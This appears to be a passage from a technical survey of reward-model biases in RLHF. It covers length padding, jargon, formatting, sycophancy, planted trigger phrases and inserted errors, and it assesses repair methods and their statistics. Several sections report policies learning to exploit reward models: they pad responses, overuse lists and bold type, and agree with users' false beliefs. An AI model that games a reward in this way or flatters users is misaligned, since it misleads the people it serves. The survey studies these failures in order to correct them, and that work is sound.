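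The drawback is the mismatch that Ackermann and colleagues described, in which the reward model is trained on text that the policy may no longer produce. A reward model may learn to detect a wrong figure in the prose of an old dataset and still miss it in the style the policy has since developed. None of the three studies trained a policy by reinforcement learning against its reward model, so their results do not measure the effect of this mismatch.

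Editing fresh responses would help, but it would not automatically stop the reward model from rewarding the policy's new habits. Suppose the policy now starts most replies with "Okay", as the counselling policy did. If the developer inserts a wrong figure into one of those replies, both versions still start with "Okay", so the pair trains the reward model to judge accuracy in such replies but gives it no training signal about the word. To stop it from rewarding "Okay", somebody has to notice the habit and edit the word out.

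Baldo and colleagues did use fresh responses, but they selected pairs instead of editing them. During training, a language model listed habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The researchers then chose some of the policy's responses that showed none of these habits and scored in the top quarter, and paired each with a response to the same prompt that showed at least one. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. The policy wrote both responses in each pair, so neither contains traces of editing. But two separately written responses differ in many ways besides the listed habit, which is the problem editing was supposed to solve.

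*Aligning Agents via Planning* suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Some test cases in its benchmark are the highest-scoring records of agents at work, with one small change that makes the text worse but leaves the recorded tool calls intact. A developer could do the same during training by sampling from the current policy, taking the response that the reward model scores highest, and damaging it slightly. At the prices that Reber and colleagues paid, the rewriting would cost little. Checking each new batch and retraining the reward model every time the policy had changed would cost more.

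## Padding, irrelevant text and length-matched pairs

A policy trained with a reward model that prefers padding soon starts to pad. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests further edits to a user's image and learns from a reward model based on clicks. In a test of ten suggestions, the reward model always scored a padded version that asked for the same edit above the original. When the researchers trained the policy on preferences alone, its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters on average, mostly through modifiers that added nothing.

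### Two opposite designs

Pairing a suggestion with a padded copy of itself varies the length while keeping the content fixed. This content-fixed pair can reveal a preference for length, but a reward model that gave every response the same score would also pass. A length-fixed pair, in which two responses have the same length but one has better content, would detect that failure. It would miss a model that scores content accurately but also adds points for length. A developer therefore needs content-fixed pairs to test the length weight b in the two-feature model and length-fixed pairs to test the quality weight a.

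Kim and colleagues (AAAI 2026) built both kinds on a large scale. They treated two responses as equally long if both fell into the same one of five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens (words or pieces of words). The bins are coarse enough that one response in the middle bin can be twice as long as another.

They began with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources and kept those in which the preferred response was longer and fell into a different bin, leaving out the most extreme differences. They sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then produced 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed rewrites.

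One source response describes a singer's career. The content-fixed rewrites add filler, repeat a point, paraphrase or switch to bullet points. One length-fixed rewrite changes the singer's "fourth studio album" to the fifth and moves the start of the career from the 1970s to the 1980s.

The training data label the original as better than its length-fixed rewrite. This makes sense when the rewrite contains a false date, but another edit type is "elaboration". Many readers would prefer the elaborated version of this response because it names two hit songs that the original leaves out.

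The check on the rewrites was also weak. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise whether two responses had the same meaning, but they labelled every content-fixed rewrite as equivalent and every length-fixed rewrite as different. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising which instruction GPT-4o-mini had received, whether or not it had followed that instruction. The classifier removed less than 1% of the rewrites.

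### The flip test

Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B. The flip test generates several versions of A shortened to B's length and several versions of B lengthened to A's length, then counts how often the ranking reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons, Kim and colleagues conclude that length drove the original preference. They flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%. Most pairs flipped either nearly always or hardly ever, so the threshold matters little. The researchers had selected pairs in which a clearly longer response had won, so the 47.4% does not describe preference data in general.

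For each flagged pair, they then built new training examples by pairing A′, the shortened version of A, with B and labelling B as the better response. They kept only the rewrites that caused a flip, which gave 198,778 pairs. They then added 213,699 length-fixed pairs and removed duplicates, leaving 412,286 training examples.

The test assumes that A′ keeps all of A's content. In the two-feature model with both weights at 1, suppose A is half a unit better than B in quality and one unit longer, so it scores 1.5 higher. Shortening A to B's length without losing quality leaves a lead of 0.5, and the ranking stays the same. If the shortening also lowers quality by 0.8, A′ scores 0.3 below B and the ranking flips, even though A was better than B. The new label is still correct for A′, so this kind of error inflates the 47.4% figure more than it corrupts the training data.

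A worse problem is that the flipped labels come from the reward model's own scores. If shortening is perfect, a flip means the reward model scores B's content above A's, which is a reason to prefer B only if those scores reflect content quality well. The paper names this reference model as OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in the paper means a base language model without preference training, and such a model's scores seem unlikely to be reliable. The baseline reward model built on it also looks unreliable, since it scored 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

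Flipping the labels also contradicts the annotators, who preferred the longer response in every source pair. Annotators do favour length, but in the counts that Wang and colleagues cite, they chose the longer response only 56 to 63% of the time. If long and short responses would otherwise win equally often, a 60% rate means that length accounts for about one in six of the longer responses' wins. The share may be higher in Kim and colleagues' pairs, where the lengths differ more, but it would have to be far higher to justify reversing nearly half of those pairs.

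### Chance-level accuracy

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline reward model on these examples. They also built a version of ODIN, an earlier method that has separate outputs for quality and length. To test for length bias, they used human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which the preferred response was at least two length bins shorter. They then trained policies against the reward models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the policies with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

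| | Baseline | ODIN | Edited pairs | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the shorter response is preferred | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50% |
| RewardBench | 48.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2, without ties | 29.3% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 25% |
| Policy's length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% | – |
| Policy's plain win rate | 28.5% | 11.3% | 32.6% | – |
| Policy's mean response length | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,118 | – |

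The paper reports the baseline's RewardBench 2 average as 25.0%, but the baseline's five category scores average 29.3%, which puts it ahead of the retrained model.

The rise from 24.9% to 49.3% shows that the reward model lost most of its preference for length, but not that it learned to judge content, since random guessing would score 50%. A model that ignored length and picked the better response 70% of the time would score about 70% on these pairs.

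The RewardBench category scores support the same conclusion. The baseline scored 71.8% on ordinary chat and 33.4% on safety. After training, the scores in all four categories were between 49.1% and 52.9%. Training seems to have removed the model's existing preferences, good and bad, and taught it few new ones.

The one clear exception is the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1% (guessing would give 25%). Many of the length-fixed edits swap one fact for another, which may have taught the model to detect wrong facts.

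The training pairs may explain why the rest went to chance. Almost none of them set a short response against a long one, because the researchers shortened A before comparing it with B, and the length-fixed pairs are matched by design. In the two-feature model, pairs of similar length put no direct pressure on b. The preference for length may have faded because extensive retraining overwrote what the model had learned before. A result with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them, supports this reading, since the same data left accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs at 24.8%.

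A more convincing test would also include pairs in which the longer response is better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of pair. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma-2-9B was right on 80.9% of pairs where annotators preferred the longer response and 47.6% where they preferred the shorter one. After a correction for length, the figures were 69.1% and 66.4%. Both are well above chance, so the corrected model still distinguishes better responses from worse ones.

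### Whether the policy result settles it

The policy result is stronger evidence than the reward-model accuracies. The length-controlled win rate roughly doubled from 17.0%, while mean response length fell by almost half from 2,061. A reward of pure noise would have left both near their starting values. The plain win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long responses.

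So the reward carried some useful signal, but it may have mostly favored shorter responses. A reward that ignored length would shorten responses only if shorter ones tended to be better. That is possible here, since a policy with 3 billion parameters may produce unnecessary text. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy against a plain length penalty, which would have shown how much brevity alone could achieve.

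They point to ODIN, whose policy gave equally short responses but won far less often. This would be good evidence that brevity is not enough if the two policies differed only in their reward models, but the extended version of the paper shows that the researchers also trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings.

The gains also look smaller against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger opponent. The length-controlled win rate rose from 2.0% to about 6.2%, and the plain win rate from 3.4% to 4.4%. As with AlpacaEval generally, the length correction may be unreliable for a policy that no longer writes long responses. The paper is also inconsistent about which of its two retrained reward models led to the 37.2% score. The policy trained with the other one scored 36.1%, so the inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion.

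### Irrelevant text

Inserting irrelevant text, such as the copper paragraph in the boiling-point answer, makes a response both worse and longer. A reward model can learn from such a pair that responses should be relevant, or only that they should be short. To separate the two, the developer can use a length-fixed pair that compares the copper version with one that has an equally long but relevant addition, such as the fact that the boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude.

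Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used a similar comparison as a test. They lengthened good responses, shortened the lengthened versions again, and also wrote long versions that drifted away from the question. An ordinary reward model scored the shortened version above the lengthened one only 24.6% of the time, so it favoured length. It scored the relevant long version above the drifting one 50.0% of the time, which is no better than chance.

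Their own reward model scored 48.0% in the comparison of lengths and 64.2% in the comparison of relevance. The ideal score for the first is 50%, because the two versions have the same content. In the comparison of relevance, 50% is the result of guessing, and 64.2% is modest because the drifting version still won more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test resembles the comparison of relevance, because people had judged one response better.

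Lu and colleagues trained a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone, and used the decoder's error as an extra signal when training the reward model. They did not train on the edited responses. A paragraph about copper in the response would make a question about boiling water harder to reconstruct. The signal can treat a refusal of a harmful request as off-topic, and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. It can also favour a false answer that stays on topic, so it does not replace pairs with inserted errors.

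Srivastava and colleagues' ties also teach relevance, because the longer or better-written of two off-topic answers should gain nothing.

### Padding a reasoning step

Process reward models, used mainly for mathematics, score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether padding also inflates these scores. They lengthened the steps of existing solutions, either by repeating a step word for word or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite it in more words. They checked 300 of the expanded versions by hand and found that 95.3% kept the original meaning. The longer steps still tended to score higher.

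Repetition is an unusually clean edit because it cannot add information or introduce an error. A policy can also easily exploit the bias. In this study, a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so padding that step could raise the score of the whole solution.

Zheng and colleagues also used the edits only for testing. Their method, CoLD, trains a second model to predict the part of the score that depends on length, then subtracts that part along with a small penalty for each token. They tested it by using it to choose the best of 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the mean length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313.

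Part of the fall in length comes from the design of the test. Eight of the 16 candidates were padded versions of the other eight, so choosing an original over its copy shortens the result without changing whether the answer is right. The gain in accuracy must come from choosing between different solutions, so it is the more informative figure. A plain length penalty reduced the length to 495 and left accuracy at 44.8%. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a penalty can remove useful steps along with redundant ones.

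They also explain why they didn't train on edited steps. Properly removing the length effect would require a version of each step without its correctness but with the same length. Ordinary training data contain no such versions, which length-fixed edits are meant to provide.

### Correcting for length without edits

The main alternatives to edited pairs change the reward model's structure or correct its scores. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), ODIN discards its length output when training the policy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* needs no retraining. It estimates the average reward of responses of similar length and subtracts that average from each score. Across 33 reward models, this method and a more flexible version raised RewardBench results by 3.11 points on average.

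Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward against length, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with the curve. Reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct short responses too little or long ones too much. When they used their Qwen2.5-7B reward model to choose the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN.

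These methods take less work than generating and checking hundreds of thousands of rewrites, and current evidence suggests they work at least as well. But they don't always transfer. When Zheng and colleagues applied the two calibration methods to a process reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 44.8% to 40.4% with one and 39.0% with the other.

Fitted length corrections may also subtract some of the credit for information along with the credit for padding, because they work from natural responses, where long answers often contain more information. An edited pair could in principle separate the two, provided that the rewrite changes the length but keeps the content.

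### When length carries information

Removing all correlation between reward and length is therefore not always the right goal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed responses and sometimes explicitly ask for them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. The correlation alone does not show how much of the remainder is a mistake, so this seemingly small reduction is hard to judge.

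The flip test has the same problem when a user asks for a complete proof, because shortening the proof removes steps the user needs. Some methods allow for length that carries information. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) vary the length correction instead of suppressing length everywhere. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, the method separates the length reward from the quality reward and recombines them according to the query. *What to Edit Next* allows longer suggestions when an edit must name an object or a region of the image. Liu and colleagues shorten a preferred response only if it is longer than the rejected one, and they cut only redundant text. If no shortened version passes their checks, the pair keeps its normal weight in training.

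A developer of edited pairs can similarly adjust the label to fit the prompt. If the user asked for a one-line answer, the padded version is worse. If the user gave no preference, a tie may be fairer. If the user asked for every step, a shortened version that omits some should be rejected. Including pairs of this last kind would also give the reward model examples in which the longer response is preferred, making it less likely to overcorrect.

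## Flattery, jargon, vagueness and formatting

Whether praise, technical terms or bullet points make a response worse depends on the reader, so a program can't determine it by counting them. A doctor, for example, may want a term that would confuse a patient. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models with human raters on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness. One of their example edits adds jargon to an answer about exercise, so that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophantic version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and the vague version replaces a specific point about visceral fat with the remark that exercise "supports health".

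### Skew and miscalibration

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they mostly used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one. GPT-4o then used double rewriting to produce two versions of each answer, one with the feature and one without it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

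Two measures compare the reward model with these verdicts:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(with) > r(without)]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[r(with) > r(without)] − h|

Here N is the number of pairs, r(with) and r(without) are the scores of the two versions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The human verdict h is 1 if the majority preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from the majority's. If people prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model scores it higher only in the other 50, skew is 50% for both the people and the model, but miscalibration is 100%. Choosing at random gives a miscalibration of about 50%.

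Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

These averages combine different kinds of error. The models favored vagueness, choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. They were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing the jargon version 47.5% of the time, whereas people chose it in 20.9% of pairs. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, so there was little to correct.

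Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

On sycophancy and length, the human raters also agreed no more than they would have by chance, so three other raters could easily have reversed many of their majority verdicts. The researchers scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and two thirds for a two-to-one split, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but those raters were three of the researchers themselves.

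### Adding the fault to the worse answer

For the repair, Bharadwaj and colleagues used the pairs described earlier, in which the feature is added to the already rejected response. The label is fairly reliable, because even someone who enjoys flattery may prefer a better answer that lacks it.

Adding flattery to the rejected answer does not isolate flattery, because the label was already correct before the edit. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 3 points and the rejected answer 1, and that flattery adds a point. The flattered answer then scores 2, which is still lower, so the model ranks the training pair correctly while continuing to reward flattery. Training does put some pressure on the model to stop rewarding flattery, because the loss is 0.31 and would fall to 0.13 if flattery added no points. But the model could reduce the loss just as much by giving the chosen answer another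 point for quality.

A developer could separate flattery from quality by adding flattery to the chosen answer in half the pairs and to the rejected answer in the other half. Quality would then predict the label and flattery would not, so the model would learn to ignore flattery instead of penalising it.

Unlike the training data, the test compares two versions of the same answer, so a fall in skew there shows that the models learned something about the feature itself. It is less clear how much the edits contributed, because the researchers did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same pairs without the added feature, and they used the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting instructions for training and testing.

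### What the repair changed

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results differ widely by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
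| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. The original models preferred flattery less often than people did and preferred lists about as often, so reducing either preference moved them away from the human rate.

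This is convincing for structure, but the evidence for sycophancy is weak. Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero, so neither of the other two rises is distinguishable from chance. The intervals are calculated as if the results before and after training were separate samples, although both come from the same pairs. A paired comparison might narrow them.

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of the pattern. Whenever a repaired model switches to the plain version, it removes a disagreement if the human majority preferred that version and creates one if not. People preferred the plain version in 79% of jargon pairs, so if the switches fell at random, every 100 of them would remove 79 disagreements and create 21. The 25.8-point fall in skew would then reduce miscalibration by 15 points, close to the measured 17. The same calculation predicts a fall of 5 points for length, compared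 with a measured 3.4, and a rise of about 8 for structure, compared with a measured 4.7.

A general penalty on each feature would therefore have produced much the same results. The models may have learned that jargon is usually bad without learning which uses are bad. A model that always rejected the jargon version would disagree with the majority on only 21% of pairs, less often than the repaired models did.

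The training also has a different target from the evaluation: Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human rate as the ideal skew, but pairs that always reject the feature push the model's rate towards zero. After training, the rate for jargon was about 22%, almost exactly the human rate, while the rate for length was 45%, still well above the human 34%. Training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

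### Lists and bold type

A few hundred edited pairs can also create a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 preference pairs that contained no lists or bold type. They added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting and labelled the formatted one as better. They then tested how often the resulting reward model preferred a formatted response to the same response without formatting:

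| Pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per feature, so the numbers are comparable. The bias was unusually easy to create here because Zhang and colleagues had removed every natural pair that might have counteracted it. But a few hundred mislabeled edits could still do real damage when the feature is rare in the rest of the data.

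Policies then learn to exploit the bias. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train policies on responses ranked by a biased reward model, and the policies used more lists and bold type. A policy that wrote new responses for each round of training used as much formatting after 20,000 prompts as a policy trained in a single round did after 60,000.

Established models have such biases too. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8%. OffsetBias is the reward model FsfairX after further fine-tuning on data meant to remove several other biases. It preferred bold type less often than FsfairX did (77.5% against 95.5%) but preferred lists more often (84.0% against 68.5%).

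Deleting every training pair that contained formatting brought both preferences close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. A reward model with a separate output for formatting, similar to ODIN's output for length, came almost as close to 50% and kept its safety accuracy at 82.9%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports comparable neutrality for DIR, which, like the separate output, doesn't need edited pairs. DIR trains the model's internal representation to carry little information about which response has the feature.

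All of these methods aim for a 50% preference, which treats formatting as irrelevant. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred lists about 90% of the time. By their standard, a model at 50% would be badly miscalibrated. Lists can make an answer easier to read, so 50% is a sensible target only if the developer believes lists add nothing.

### A planted phrase

Researchers rarely know how strongly a natural dataset rewards flattery, so some plant a phrase in the training data and see whether the reward model learns to favour it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it independently to each response, exactly one response has the phrase in 68% of training pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it is the chosen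 one.

At test time they added the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so its presence was unrelated to quality. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. This is close to the roughly 62% expected if the model judged by the phrase alone whenever only one response had it. Such pairs make up 42% of the test, and the model would get half of them right while keeping its original accuracy on the rest.

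The researchers' own model, CausalRM, fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. It divides the internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from the first alone. A second output predicts preferences from the other part, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail, to keep information about preferences out of that part. It is unclear why this removes the planted phrase, which does predict preferences in the training data. ODIN and another method scored 66.7% and 67.1% on the same test, even though the researchers had specified which feature both should remove.

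This test measures whether a reward model relies on an opening phrase that correlates with the label. Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophancy, but the phrase contains no agreement or praise. It comes from *RRM* (2024), which used it as an arbitrary artifact. A real tendency to agree with users is much harder to detect.

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Reward Hacking*) planted a more suitable phrase, "Yes, you are right," at the same rates and then trained policies. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts. That fell to 19.8% with a reward model trained to score responses similarly with or without the phrase, within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones. However, the user always suggested the correct answer in these prompts, so the phrase was true.

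The placement of the phrase in the test matters too. The DIR experiments planted "Yes, you are right." in 80% of training pairs and varied how often it appeared on the chosen side. They tested the models on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. An ordinary reward model gave these results:

| Planted phrases on the chosen side | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected responses |
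|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |

In the last row, the phrase appears mostly in rejected responses, as flattery does in edited pairs. The model learned to penalise the phrase, which raised accuracy on the second test because the phrase appears only in wrong answers there. A developer who relied on that test would mistake overcorrection for robustness. Adding the phrase to both sides, as Yang and colleagues did, reveals a penalty as well as a preference.

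### When people like the feature

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, but as the title indicates, those responses were not necessarily good for them. This counts against using the human rate as the target for flattery, even if it is a reasonable target for lists.

The human rate also depends on who is judging and what the user said. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew its annotators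 from five countries.

Much of this preference is harmless because it appears when the user is right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model calibrated to the Chatbot Arena votes would learn to reward agreement with these invalid claims, which the Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured.

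Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose a target that doesn't depend on the human rate. Training should not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. Suppose the policy initially agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its responses, and the reward model gives each of those responses g points more than a correction. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning that they analyse, the share after training is

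p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of optimisation. With p = 0.3 and β = g = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 54%. Subtracting one point from every agreeing response brings it back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty just large enough to prevent the increase changes the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

The penalty applies only when the user is wrong. This matters because reward models do not favour agreement on every question. For each question with a suggested wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for 30 to 40% of questions. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This variation may help explain why Fein and colleagues got inconsistent results when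 they tried to remove agreement from reward models as if it were a single feature.

Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with their proposed penalty, and a developer would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. The penalty also does not address any sycophancy the policy started with.

Edited pairs could make the same distinction through their labels. The version that agrees with the user would be rejected when the user is wrong and chosen when the user is right. In the second case, only added praise would count against a response. This requires a fact check for each prompt but no new preference judgements. A fact check cannot settle matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the developer still has to decide how agreeable the policy should be on those questions.

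## Inserted factual and reasoning errors

Inserted errors have more dependable labels than flattery or jargon, provided that the edit makes the answer wrong, because an error such as a wrong boiling point doesn't help any reader. They also train the reward model on quality directly, as the length-matched errors did in the two-feature model.

### Making the error hard to spot

A reward model learns little from a pair if it already scores the response with the error lower. Developers therefore try to make hard negatives, rejected responses that differ from the chosen ones only in the error. They change one figure, name, sign, proof step or line of code and keep the style and length the same. Zheng and colleagues found that step-level reward models tend to score longer steps higher, so length matters even within a single step.

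Simple rules can insert errors into numbers. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests language models that judge mathematical reasoning, shifts a number by one or two, swaps two of its digits or changes a single digit. Some of its edits corrupt the reasoning but leave the final answer correct, so a judge that rejects such a solution must have assessed the reasoning.

*Tricky²* (2026) uses a language model to insert bugs into code. The model is instructed to add exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting unchanged, and report the character positions of the inserted code. Recording where an error was inserted shows which step to label as wrong and lets a developer check whether a critic found that error or flagged something else.

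Language models often insert errors that are too easy to find. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote errors meant to invalidate a paper's claims. A filter for invalid errors removed about 1% of them, but only 39% of Gemini's and 7% of GPT-5's remained after the filters for easy errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) sets the difficulty in advance by asking for subtle, clear or blatant errors. It also includes a copy of each paper without inserted errors to measure false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error.

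### One wrong step and the steps after it

Suppose a math problem asks how much money a baker has left after paying for flour. The baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, burns 7 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 5 and sells each bag for £3. Two sacks of flour cost £4 each. The developer takes a correct solution, changes the number of bags in step 3 from 13 to 14, and recalculates the steps that use it.

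| Step | Correct solution | With the error | Label if all later steps count as wrong | Label if only dependent steps count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 72 − 7 = 65 rolls | 72 − 7 = 65 rolls | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | 65 ÷ 5 = 13 bags | 65 ÷ 5 = 14 bags | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | 13 × £3 = £39 | 14 × £3 = £42 | Wrong | Wrong |
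| 5 | Flour: 2 × £4 = £8 | Flour: 2 × £4 = £8 | Wrong | Correct |
| 6 | £39 − £8 = £31 | £42 − £8 = £34 | Wrong | Wrong |

A reward model that scores whole answers needs only one label, which marks the correct solution as chosen and the other as rejected. The label does not indicate where the error is.

Recalculating the later steps makes the error harder to find. If step 4 still read 13 × £3, the final answer would be right, and a model could detect a problem from the mismatch between 14 and 13 without doing the division.

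A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so every step it trains on needs a label. Researchers disagree about how to label steps after an error, such as steps 4 to 6, where the arithmetic is correct but two of the three steps build on a wrong number. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step, so those steps need no labels. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) labels the wrong step and all later ones as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reaches the same labels by judging the whole solution up to each step, including any earlier error.

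*Beyond the First Error* (2025) considers whether a later step builds on the error or corrects it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, applies a similar rule and accepts steps that do not rely on the error, so it would mark the flour calculation as correct. Step 4 would get the same error type as step 3, a calculation error, even though 14 × 3 is 42.

The choice of label has a large effect on training. If the model gives step 5 a 90% probability of being correct, the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the label is "correct" and 2.30 when it is "wrong". Combining datasets with different labeling rules would push the model in opposite directions on similar steps.

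Labelling everything after the error as wrong works well for finding the first mistake. But it gives no credit when the model later corrects 65 ÷ 5 to 13 and recovers. Language models often revisit earlier steps in long solutions, so the dependence rule seems better for training a policy to correct itself.

### Bugs inserted by programmers

OpenAI used inserted errors to train CriticGPT, a language model that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement.

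The same contractor then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and these rankings trained the reward model for CriticGPT. Because the contractor knew where the bug was, they could more easily judge whether a review had caught it. Contractors agreed with one another more often when comparing these reviews than when comparing reviews of unmodified code.

Contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. In a comparison judged by GPT-4 instead of people, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both sets of bugs, so training on inserted bugs also helped with ChatGPT's own.

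The training also helped on tasks other than code. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so for 6% of "flawless" answers, but that group was not limited to answers in which a critic had reported a problem.

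### Good answers to a different question

A language model asked to write a bad answer may write one that is obviously bad. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model change the question slightly and write a good answer to the new question. For example, the model could change the altitude in the boiling-point question from 2,000 metres to 200. "About 99 °C" would then be a good answer to the new question but wrong for the original.

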